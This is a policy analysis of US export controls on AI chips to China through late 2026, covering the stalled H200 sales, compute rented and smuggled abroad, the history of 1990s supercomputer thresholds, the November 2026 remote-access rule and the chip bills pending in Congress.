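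The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that which chips China can buy "matters far less than how many". This is true for much of AI development. Research consists largely of many separate experiments that each need only a modest number of chips, and OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research. Serving small and medium-sized models, generating training data and supporting a large number of AI companies can also be divided easily among older chips, with higher cost as the main disadvantage.

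Extra H200s are a poor substitute for better chips in a few uses, such as giving fast answers from a very large model or running AI agents with long inputs. A cloud company competing abroad on price also needs efficient chips, because its customers can go to a rival that produces the same tokens for a fraction of the cost.

For the largest training runs at 8 bits, a developer with enough money and electricity can make up for slower chips by using more of them. If rivals move to 4-bit training, hardware failures and network limits could make an H200 cluster with the same computing power impractical.

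If the aim of export controls is to preserve a lead in total computing power, a chip's age is a poor test of whether to allow its export. A million H200s have about 30% more total processing performance than 400,000 of the newer B30As that Trump refused to sell. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) similarly argue in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that the current rules focus on keeping China's chips a generation behind when they should focus on keeping America's total computing power ahead.

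## What happened to the H200 sales that Washington approved?

In early November 2026, eleven months after President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong. Beijing was refusing to let them into mainland China in bulk, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Nvidia's revenue suggests that Chinese customers had bought at most 120,000 H200s. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were using data centres abroad to rent far more American computing power than 120,000 H200s provide.

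### From announcement to halt

The table below follows the H200 through 2026. Ages count from mid-2024, because the chip reached customers over the course of that year. The last two columns show how far the H200 trails the best American chip in total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth.

| Date | Event | H200's age (years) | Best US chip on sale | Processing gap | Bandwidth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
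| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces the sales | 1.4 | B300 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing begins | 1.5 | B300 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| May 2026 | Ten Chinese companies have US approval, none has chips | 1.9 | B300 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Mid-July 2026 | Deliveries still negligible | 2.0 | B300 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 19 August 2026 | Press reports first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent | 2.1 | B300 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
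| 25 October 2026 | Quarter with $2.4 billion of sales ends | 2.3 | Rubin | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping | 2.4 | Rubin | 8.8 | 4.0 |

The H200 fell no further behind the frontier for the first eight months, because the B300 was still the best chip an American customer could buy. Rubin began shipping around the end of August, within weeks of the first sizeable H200 deliveries to China. By mid-November, five cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, had Rubin racks, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). By then, Hopper chips such as the H200 were also probably near the end of their use in frontier training.

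American licences were not scarce by then. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, says each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a reported cap of 75,000. Ten licences at those sizes would cover 750,000 to a million H200s, about as many as the Institute for Progress thought the US volume cap would allow in total.

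Hardly any of those chips were delivered at first. Brookings found that Chinese companies had bought no H200s by mid-May. In July, Li (2026) still described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, although more buyers had licences. ByteDance and Tencent then received roughly 10,000 chips each. At the reported price of $27,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to 25 October would equal about 89,000 H200s, which roughly fits Reuters' report that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

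Most of the chips in Hong Kong were probably unsold, and Nvidia or its server partners probably still owned them. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $16 billion, and Nvidia can have earned at most about a fifth of that from H200s in China over two quarters. In August, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers.

### The halt, and Huang's return

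Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. AsiaOne reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the US government had issued its remote-access rule the day before. But that rule appears to have left the January licensing policy in place, so it did not force Nvidia to stop. The unsold stock was enough commercial reason not to send more. Politics may also have played a part. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had reportedly resigned as chief executive five days earlier, and Nvidia was setting up a board committee to oversee export controls.

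Huang returned on 23 November, and by early December there was no public sign that shipments had resumed. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press story from 1 December, still describes the halt and mentions no change. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter, issued before Huang's return, assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China. Huang kept arguing for the sales, saying in remarks prepared for Congress that shutting out American suppliers would give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

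### What Beijing allowed

Every Chinese purchase of H200s needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. According to AsiaOne, the technology publication The Information reported in July that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited quantities for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors for inference where they could.

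This division makes technical sense, because the H200's advantage over Huawei's chips is largest in training. Still, 200,000 H200s together match only about 89,000 B300s in 8-bit speed, and several companies would have had to share them.

Beijing also wanted buyers to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland, preferably in Hong Kong. According to Tom's Hardware, Hong Kong cannot supply enough electricity to run them. In eight-chip servers running at maximum power, 600,000 H200s would need about 765 megawatts, not including cooling.

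Brookings compares the policy to China's treatment of foreign payment cards. In the early 2000s, Chinese authorities kept Visa and Mastercard, which had better networks, out of domestic payments to give China UnionPay time to catch up. Mastercard didn't process its first domestic transaction in China until 2024. On this view, officials accept somewhat weaker AI models for a few years in return for a strong chip industry later. Brookings adds that they seem to care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model, which would make the wait easier to accept.

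### Why sales were weak

Industrial policy is the explanation with the most direct evidence. The instruction to use Chinese chips for inference is hard to explain in any other way. Nvidia also told investors in its quarterly filing that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the first half of its financial year, EconoTimes reports.

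A related worry was that Washington might cut off the supply, as it had with the H20 in April 2025. Brookings infers that Chinese officials learned from this not to build on American chips. Later events made the worry look reasonable, since a company that had planned its data centres around the H200 would have lost its supplier about three months after the first deliveries. After Huang's return, the state-backed Global Times warned readers not to expect looser American restrictions and called for more self-reliance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

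There is weaker evidence that Chinese authorities feared the chip itself was insecure. They did cite security when they told companies not to buy the H20 in 2025. But if they had seriously suspected the H200 of containing a back door, they probably would not have let the country's leading AI companies train models on it. Security may still have been one reason for keeping the numbers small.

American conditions delayed the first sales, and the 25% tariff raised the price. But neither explains why sales stayed low after May, because the US licences covered several times as many chips as Beijing was willing to let in. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the chips there left the United States legally, they had already met Washington's conditions and lacked only Beijing's approval.

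The H200's age seems to have mattered least. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. That is roughly $115,000 per chip, including its share of the server, compared with Nvidia's reported asking price of $27,000 for the chip alone. A Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan, at least three times as much as an H200 server. If those were B300 servers, they had 2.25 times the H200 server's 8-bit speed, so the H200 was still the better buy for training.

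Chinese companies were even ordering Nvidia products weaker than the H200. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These orders could fall through and may also need Beijing's consent, but their list price is more than ten times what Nvidia earned from H200s in China.

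Buyers also had a commercial reason to prefer Nvidia. Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing and AI, and Brookings notes that the three companies would rather not depend on a rival for chips.

Keeping the H200s out was expensive. At the October American list rent of $3.62 an hour per chip, less running costs of about $0.45, 600,000 of them would earn about $1.4 billion a month. A large new supply would push rents down, and American rents may be a poor guide to Chinese ones, but the chips were plainly worth using.

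Brookings concluded in June that American chip companies had no share of China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their old position. The claim about market share was out of date within about two months, when ByteDance and Tencent received their H200s. By November, Nvidia's forecast for data-centre products in China was back at zero.

### Computing power from abroad

For most of 2026, developers limited to chips bought legally in mainland China were further behind than US law required, because the H200 was legal but unavailable. Developers that rented chips abroad could be much closer to the frontier. When King wrote in May, US rules barred sales of Blackwell chips to Chinese customers but did not limit how many they could use through the cloud. A Chinese company renting B300s in Malaysia was using the latest generation of chips.

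How much computing power Chinese companies rented is uncertain. King's upper estimate is about 9 million H100-equivalents, but that is everything available for rent to anyone, so Chinese use must be far lower. King starts from the roughly 20 million sold worldwide between 2022 and the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves 16 million, subtracting what American frontier developers use leaves 11 million, and further deductions account for the rest. King's lower estimate, 670,000, is the total that journalists have reported Chinese companies renting, and King thinks the real number is probably close to it.

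| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s sold by late October 2026 | at most 120,000 | Nvidia's sales and reported price |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | Reuters' sources |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | ChinaTalk's estimate |
| Rented abroad, reported deals | 670,000 | King's lower estimate |
| Rented abroad, modelled | 1,026,000 | ChinaTalk's estimate |

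According to ChinaTalk's figures, rented and smuggled chips made up about half of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies could use. Brookings called the reported evasion of US controls marginal in scale, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Even King's lower estimate of rented computing power alone is more than five times that of the licensed H200s.

ChinaTalk's total has some independent support, though less than it first appears. ChinaTalk's second study worked out that Chinese developers need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to train and serve their models, including 128,000 for training. It then assumed that the whole fleet works at 20% of capacity:

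558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

At 30%, the total would be 1.9 million, about the same as the first study's count without rented chips. The two studies agree only if the 20% figure is right, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

These totals also do not show how much of the computing power came from newer chips, because they count Hoppers and Blackwells together in H100-equivalents. Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's total capacity at the end of 2025. If they made up the same share of the capacity that Chinese companies rented, those companies had 270,000 to 410,000 H100-equivalents of Blackwell computing power, or very roughly 110,000 to 160,000 chips. That would be two to three times the computing power of all the licensed H200s. The true share could be higher, because many of the data centres in South-East Asia are new, or lower if Chinese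 customers rented whatever was cheapest.

Estimates of smuggling differ even more. The Institute for Progress assumes smuggling equal to some 700,000 H100s in 2026 alone, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all the smuggled chips in China. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His statement confirms that smuggling happens but does not help settle its scale.

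### Did Chinese companies train their leading models on Blackwell?

This is plausible, but harder to establish than access to the chips. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work on AI models. He did not name a model or a generation of chip in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of Chinese language models released up to 2024 used Western hardware, but Blackwell had barely begun shipping in 2024.

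The number of chips needed would not have been an obstacle. Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3 implies that about 5,000 GB300s could in theory complete the main training run for a model of that size in 50 days. Those chips have about as much computing power as 12,500 H100s, or little more than 1% of what ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent. Since November 2026, a Chinese company renting that many GB300s abroad would be at about 25 times the threshold in the new remote-access rule.

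## What happens to a fixed performance limit as technology advances?

The main licence threshold for AI chips bound for China has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 since October 2022. That was 30% of the H100's TPP when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the threshold, and it is now 3.4% of Rubin's. American chips improved while the threshold stayed the same, so the limit became stricter without BIS deciding to tighten it by that much. The January 2026 ceiling of 21,000 fell from 35% of the best American chip's TPP to 15% in its first eight months.

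Other changes make a fixed limit harder to defend. Ordinary products get faster, so some that nobody meant to control eventually need an export licence. Manufacturers in the buyer's country also improve, and once they can make enough chips above the limit, refusing to sell similar ones achieves little. Huawei's Ascend 910C passed the 4,800 threshold in 2024, but Huawei makes so few that Chinese companies still pay large premiums for American chips.

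### How the supercomputer limits kept rising

The US government had the same problem with supercomputer export controls in the 1990s. Exporters needed a licence for machines rated above a set level, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), separate from the main panel's findings, argued that advances in computing had already made fixed thresholds obsolete.

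The table shows how the limit rose over time. The figures come from government audits and a Congressional Research Service report, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). From October 1995, the figures are for civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China and Russia.

| Change announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
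| 1992 | 195 |
| 1993–94 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. If it had stayed at 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), it would soon have covered home computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that a typical new desktop in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

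Officials set the later limits by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they chose 28,000. By January 2002 the reference point was reportedly a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated at 190,000:

190,000 ÷ 26,000 ≈ 7.3 ≈ 4 (more processors) × 1.8 (faster processors).

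Faster processors therefore account for less than a twofold increase. The rest came from treating a much larger machine as ordinary.

### A test for where to put the limit

The increase to 7,000 relied on a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, proposed a test that any limit should pass:

level that governments cannot control < limit < level that important military uses require.

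A limit below the lower bound burdens exporters without denying foreign buyers anything, because they can already get the computers. With a limit above the upper bound, buyers can legally get a machine good enough for the military work. The lower bound rises with the market, but the requirements of a particular military job stay roughly the same. Once the lower bound passes those requirements, no limit can keep foreign buyers from doing that job, and the government has to base the control on more demanding uses or give it up.

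Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many American national security programs ran on computers rated at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. That left a fairly narrow range for a limit meant to last more than a year or two, and the Clinton administration set its limit at the bottom of that range.

Their judgement of what governments could control rested on six features of a computer:

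- its processing power
- how easily its owner could upgrade it
- its physical size
- how many units the maker had sold
- whether it sold them directly or through resellers
- the price of the cheapest version

Some have argued that export controls on a computer model could no longer be enforced after it had been on open sale for about two years, because by then the first owners were replacing their machines and the manufacturer no longer knew where the old ones went.

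In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) set out three premises behind any such limit. Some important military problems must require high-performance computers, some countries of concern must be capable of pursuing those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. If any of these premises is false, there is no good place to set the limit.

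### The auditors' criticisms

Congress's auditors found little evidence for the numbers. In *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) said the Stanford study had asserted that computers were uncontrollable without showing it. The study said computers became hard to track at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units. It also called the cost of preventing leaks intolerable without estimating it.

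GAO concluded that China could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated overseas sales, and the few Japanese and European competitors faced similar controls at home. China's own computers were believed to reach about 2,500 MTOPS. China had announced one at 13,000 MTOPS, but US officials could not confirm it.

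The upper bound had even less support. Commerce and Defense had asked the Stanford team to assess what countries of concern could do with high-performance computers. The team lacked the data, so it described American uses instead. The government then raised the limits without doing its own threat assessment. Two and a half years later, the Department of Energy finished a study of nuclear weapons uses and found that these computers could have their greatest effect on China's nuclear programme, especially if a treaty banned weapons tests.

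By 2000, engineers could also exceed the limits by joining ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters. In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, GAO (2000) reported clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the newest limit for a single machine. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said people in China and India knew how to build such clusters, though running them well was harder. Goodman and colleagues had warned about clustering in 1995. Their evidence was as thin as GAO said, but their warning proved correct.

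The White House also repeatedly neglected the upper bound. GAO found that the report justifying the August 2000 increase discussed 22 military uses, while the 1998 study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit, including 47 that ran on machines between the old limit of 20,000 and the new one of 28,000. GAO made similar complaints about the next two increases in *Inadequate Justification for Relaxation of Computer Controls* (2001) and *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002). The government kept the limit above the performance of computers that were becoming common and did little to check which military uses the higher limits would allow.

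Regularly raising the limit saved a lot of paperwork. The number of export licences that Commerce approved for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, although GAO cautioned that the higher limit might not explain the whole drop.

### Replacing the measure

GAO's 2000 report also criticised the measure itself, because a computer's MTOPS rating depended mostly on its processors' clock rate and did not account for how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory or move it between parts. Experts had found that actual performance differed from the rating by a factor of two. TPP has the same weakness, and it can misstate a chip's performance by a larger factor when the chip is used to serve large models.

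In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops. The United States adopted the new measure in 2006. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that it counts additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. It suited scientific simulation, which needs that precision, but it would be a very poor guide to AI chips. Nvidia's B300 does only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with at least 34 trillion for the older H200. BIS needed another measure for AI and adopted TPP, which may also go out of date if developers come to depend more on memory and links between chips than on arithmetic.

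### AI has no level that is enough

The Stanford test works best for jobs with a known requirement. Even in the 1990s those requirements were rough estimates, and Goodman, Wolcott and Homer warned that running a problem on a computer of a certain speed did not prove that it needed that speed. But officials could at least compare a proposed limit with a list of military uses.

AI has no comparable list. Developers generally get better models by using more computing power, and nobody has identified an amount that would be enough for a country's military or economic purposes. Better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, while competition between developers raises the amount needed to train a leading model. A limit meant to keep one dangerous ability out of reach would therefore have to fall over time, whereas one meant to preserve an American lead could rise.

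A fixed limit becomes more restrictive relative to the frontier as chips improve, and this is more valuable for AI than it was for supercomputers. Customers compare AI companies' models, so a Chinese company with H200s is worse off when its competitors get Rubins. Faster American supercomputers don't harm a weapons laboratory whose own computer can already run the simulation it needs.

Small leaks also do less damage when the controlled goods are AI chips. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and accepted the maximum fine of $8.5 million over computers that had gone to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A few computers can make a real difference to such a laboratory, but frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, so a few smuggled H200s are almost useless for it. By the Stanford study's unit counts, AI chips were uncontrollable almost from the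 start, yet a control on them can leak and still keep most of its effect. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips provide only about a sixth of the computing power that Chinese companies can use.

### The gaming card that crossed the limit

AI chip limits have already reached consumer products. Nvidia released the RTX 4090, then its best graphics card for gamers, in October 2022 at $1,599. It can do about 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. That is 6% more than the A100's.

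The card lacked fast links to other chips, so it needed no licence until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link condition in 2023. The card was then 10% over the threshold. BIS had tried to spare consumer products by exempting chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres from the density test. These chips faced none of the new restrictions as long as their TPP stayed below 4,800. Above that, the exporter had to at least notify BIS, which could then demand a licence.

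Nvidia responded with a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D. It did the same with the next generation:

| Card | TPP, standard version | TPP, Chinese version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 and 4090 D | 5,285 | 4,708 | 11% |
| RTX 5090 and 5090 D | 6,704 | 4,750 | 29% |

The standard card's TPP rose by 27% between generations, while the Chinese version's rose by 1%. The fixed limit therefore came to restrict a product made for gamers, and then widened the gap between the Chinese and standard versions.

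The harm to Chinese gamers was small because Nvidia kept the 5090 D's graphics hardware largely intact and cut mainly its AI speed. The cards are also relevant to AI, since a 4090 can run small models well even with only 24 gigabytes of memory. So far, only Nvidia's most expensive gaming card in each generation has exceeded the limit. The next card down in 2025, the RTX 5080, has a TPP of about 3,600. The AI limit is reaching ordinary products much more slowly than the supercomputer limits did.

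### The November 2026 limit on remote access

A limit on single chips does not restrict what a customer can do with many of them, which was GAO's main point in 2000. The BIS rule of November 2026 limits the total computing power, but only for what data centres provide to companies from China and other restricted countries.

Before the rule on remote access, renting out computing power did not count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to treat remote access more like physical shipments. The rule's text, which Johnson (2026) quotes in *Commerce moves to place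 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, also gives a more specific aim of making it harder for these companies to train advanced models.

According to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to any country if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of the chips involved.

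The control continues after delivery. An operator that later starts providing more than the limit to Chinese customers also needs a licence for that change of use. Re-exporting a foreign-made server that contains the chips requires a licence too, however small their share of its value. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

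The rule counts linked data centres as one, defining them as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. This stops an operator from dividing one large cluster among several addresses. Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts of computing power at separate sites, which would be useless for a large training run but workable for inference.

Replacing all their rented capacity that way would be impractical. The 670,000 H100-equivalents in King's lower estimate would require nearly 900 unconnected data centres, each at the limit, if the limit applies to the combined computing power a site provides to all its Chinese customers. The law firms' summaries leave some doubt about whether it does. Wiley describes computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural and urges the industry to comment on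 how the total is calculated. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The number of chips at the limit is 12,000,000 divided by the TPP of each:

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the limit | Total 8-bit speed, in H200s | Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 758 | 3,600 |
| B300 in a rack | 60,000 | 200 | 505 | 1,600 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 758 | 1,600 |
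| Rubin Ultra, planned | about 280,000 | 43 | – | – |

Under a fixed TPP limit, a customer who moves from H200s to Rubins can use only a ninth as many chips but gets the same total 8-bit speed. A customer who moves to B300s gets less 8-bit speed, because the B300's extra 4-bit speed counts towards its TPP. With either newer chip, the customer gets less than half the total memory bandwidth that the H200s would provide.

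For serving large mixture-of-experts models, though, newer hardware makes the limit looser. Based on SemiAnalysis' results for DeepSeek R1, 200 GB300s in racks would do the work of 2,400 to 3,800 H200s, which is three to five times as many H200s as the rule allows without a licence.

The limit is far too low for frontier training with any of these chips. A run the size of Meituan's LongCat 2.0 would take 758 H200s more than two years. Fine-tuning an existing model or training a small one would still be possible.

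BIS had used a higher figure less than two years earlier. The worldwide chip rule of January 2025 let each eligible buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes this amount as posing no significant national security risk. The two figures are not directly comparable because the earlier one covered a year's purchases and did not apply to Chinese buyers. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January rule, and has now formally rescinded most of it.

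A fixed limit on total performance falls behind the frontier faster than a fixed limit per chip, because the largest clusters grow faster than chips improve. Twelve million TPP is already about one two-thousandth of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

The limit will also affect smaller customers. One 72-chip Rubin rack has a TPP of about 10 million, so a data centre that provides two racks to a Chinese company is already over the limit. If the best chip's TPP keeps growing 1.7-fold a year, a single eight-chip server will reach 12 million in early 2031.

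## Should the limit stay fixed, follow the US frontier or follow Chinese chips?

In early December 2026, Congress was about to write a performance limit for AI chips into law, which would make it harder to change than a BIS regulation. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The act uses fixed numbers, but lawmakers and officials have also proposed limits that would move with the best American chip, the best Chinese chip or each country's total computing power.

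### Fixed numbers in two bills

A number in a statute gives companies certainty and keeps the administration from changing its mind, as it did over the H20 in 2025. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) four days before Trump cleared the H200. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence for a data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Its other limits fit closely around the H20:

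| Property | Refused from | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, if performance density is 1.6 or more | 2,400 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,100 | 4,000 |
| Link bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,100 | 900 |
| Memory and link bandwidth together (GB/s) | 5,000 | 4,900 |

According to Tom's Hardware, the best chips Nvidia and AMD could sell in China under the bill would be the H20 and the MI308. That is right for the H20, but the MI308 may not qualify. It comes from the same family as the MI300X, which has memory bandwidth of 5,300 GB/s, and if it kept that memory, it would exceed the bill's limit. The Commerce Department could not change the bill's limits for 30 months. The bill has not moved since the Senate referred it to committee, according to wtfvote.us's tracker page *SAFE Chips Act of 2025*, and it isn't part of the defence package.

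The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced in April, would set a higher limit for older chips than for newer ones. In June, Representative Brian Mast offered a version with the same performance levels in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Both would ban sales of any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same ceiling as in the January rule. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban would start at 4,800, or lower for dense chips. Both texts would therefore bar a new chip as fast as the H200, whereas the January rule left some doubt about whether a new chip could qualify.

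Slower and older chips, including the H200 and the H20, would still need a licence, and BIS would have to notify two congressional committees 30 days before granting one. The House text lets Congress block the sale with a joint resolution, but the president could veto that resolution.

The act codifies only part of the January rule, although the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says it codifies the rule. The June text keeps the ceiling of 21,000 but leaves the January limit on memory bandwidth out of its outright ban. It would also cancel all existing licences and halt new ones until the Commerce Department gave Congress a national AI strategy, for which it sets no deadline. BIS could not revise the performance levels until two years after that, so they would stay fixed at least until the end of 2028.

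The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, and Congress had not passed it by the next day. The 18-month ban that The Business Times describes would last until about June 2028. By then, Blackwell will be three and a half years old and close to the end of its use in frontier training, if it lasts about as long as earlier chips.

A fixed limit fails once the buyer's own industry makes chips that exceed it. The performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C, out since 2024, is two and a half times the SAFE bill's main limit, and the Ascend 960PR, due in 2027, would exceed a limit of 21,000. American chips below either limit could still find buyers while Huawei's output is small, but blocking slightly faster ones would deny China less and less.

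### Limits tied to American chips

Some officials would let the limit rise with the American frontier, to keep American companies ahead while Nvidia keeps selling in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's defence of the H20 as "fourth best" and Trump's idea of a weakened Blackwell chip both compared what China would get with what Americans could buy. Lutnick also suggested that the H20 decision was part of a wider deal over rare earths, according to The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs*.

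Regulators could define the lag in generations or in time. With a three-year lag, for example,

limit today = TPP of the best American chip on sale three years ago.

For January 2027, this gives a limit of about 20,900, the TPP of AMD's MI300X, which was on sale by the start of 2024. For December 2028, it gives 60,000, the TPP of the B300. Measuring the lag in years is better than measuring it in generations because a company can decide what counts as a generation. If the rule allowed chips two generations old, Nvidia could make Blackwell chips eligible for sale in China by launching its next architecture in small numbers. A percentage limit is no safer, since half of Rubin's TPP is 70,000, which is more than the B300's.

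The larger problem is that a chip's rank in Nvidia's lineup is a poor guide to how much it would add in China. The H20 ranked well below Nvidia's best chips, but in July 2025 a group of national-security professionals called it "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). If Nvidia improves faster than Huawei, a rule that keeps the limit a constant lag behind Nvidia's best chips lets China buy chips increasingly far ahead of its own.

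Another proposal from Banks, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have made exporters certify that Americans had priority in buying advanced chips before any went to countries such as China. The performance thresholds for chips covered by this requirement include memory bandwidth so as to cover the H20, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. The Senate passed the measure in 2025, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support and Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill. Part of the idea survived in the January rule, which makes exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

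The GAIN approach restricts sales only while chips are scarce. When supply is plentiful, exporters can truthfully say that no American buyer is waiting for chips, and China can buy as many as the other rules allow.

### A limit just above China's best chip

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wants to use Chinese chips as the benchmark. He called for a "floating technical benchmark" in July 2025 (Nextgov, *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership*, 2025) and set out the details in a letter to Lutnick in August (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). His proposal would let American companies sell China chips that are at most marginally better than the most advanced chip it can make "at a commercially relevant scale". The aim is to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware without helping them much.

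Each year, American intelligence agencies would assess China's chips and production capacity. BIS would then set limits on TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar also wanted to apply the limits to chips that Chinese customers use through American cloud companies.

The rule would have blocked the H200, which Trump cleared less than four months later, because its advantages over the 910C are more than marginal. The H200 has 32% more TPP and 50% more memory bandwidth.

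Officials would first have to decide which Chinese chips count. In December 2025 Moolenaar himself wrote that Huawei's flagship, the 910C, seemed to come from Taiwan and South Korea rather than China, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. If the 910C were excluded, the benchmark in 2027 would be the Ascend 950DT, and the limit on TPP would fall by a third. Officials would also have to judge how many units of a chip China must make for it to count. Lutnick's department projected that Huawei could make up to 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and Moolenaar called China's production a fraction of America's. Yet Moolenaar used the 910C as the benchmark, so he apparently considered that number commercially relevant.

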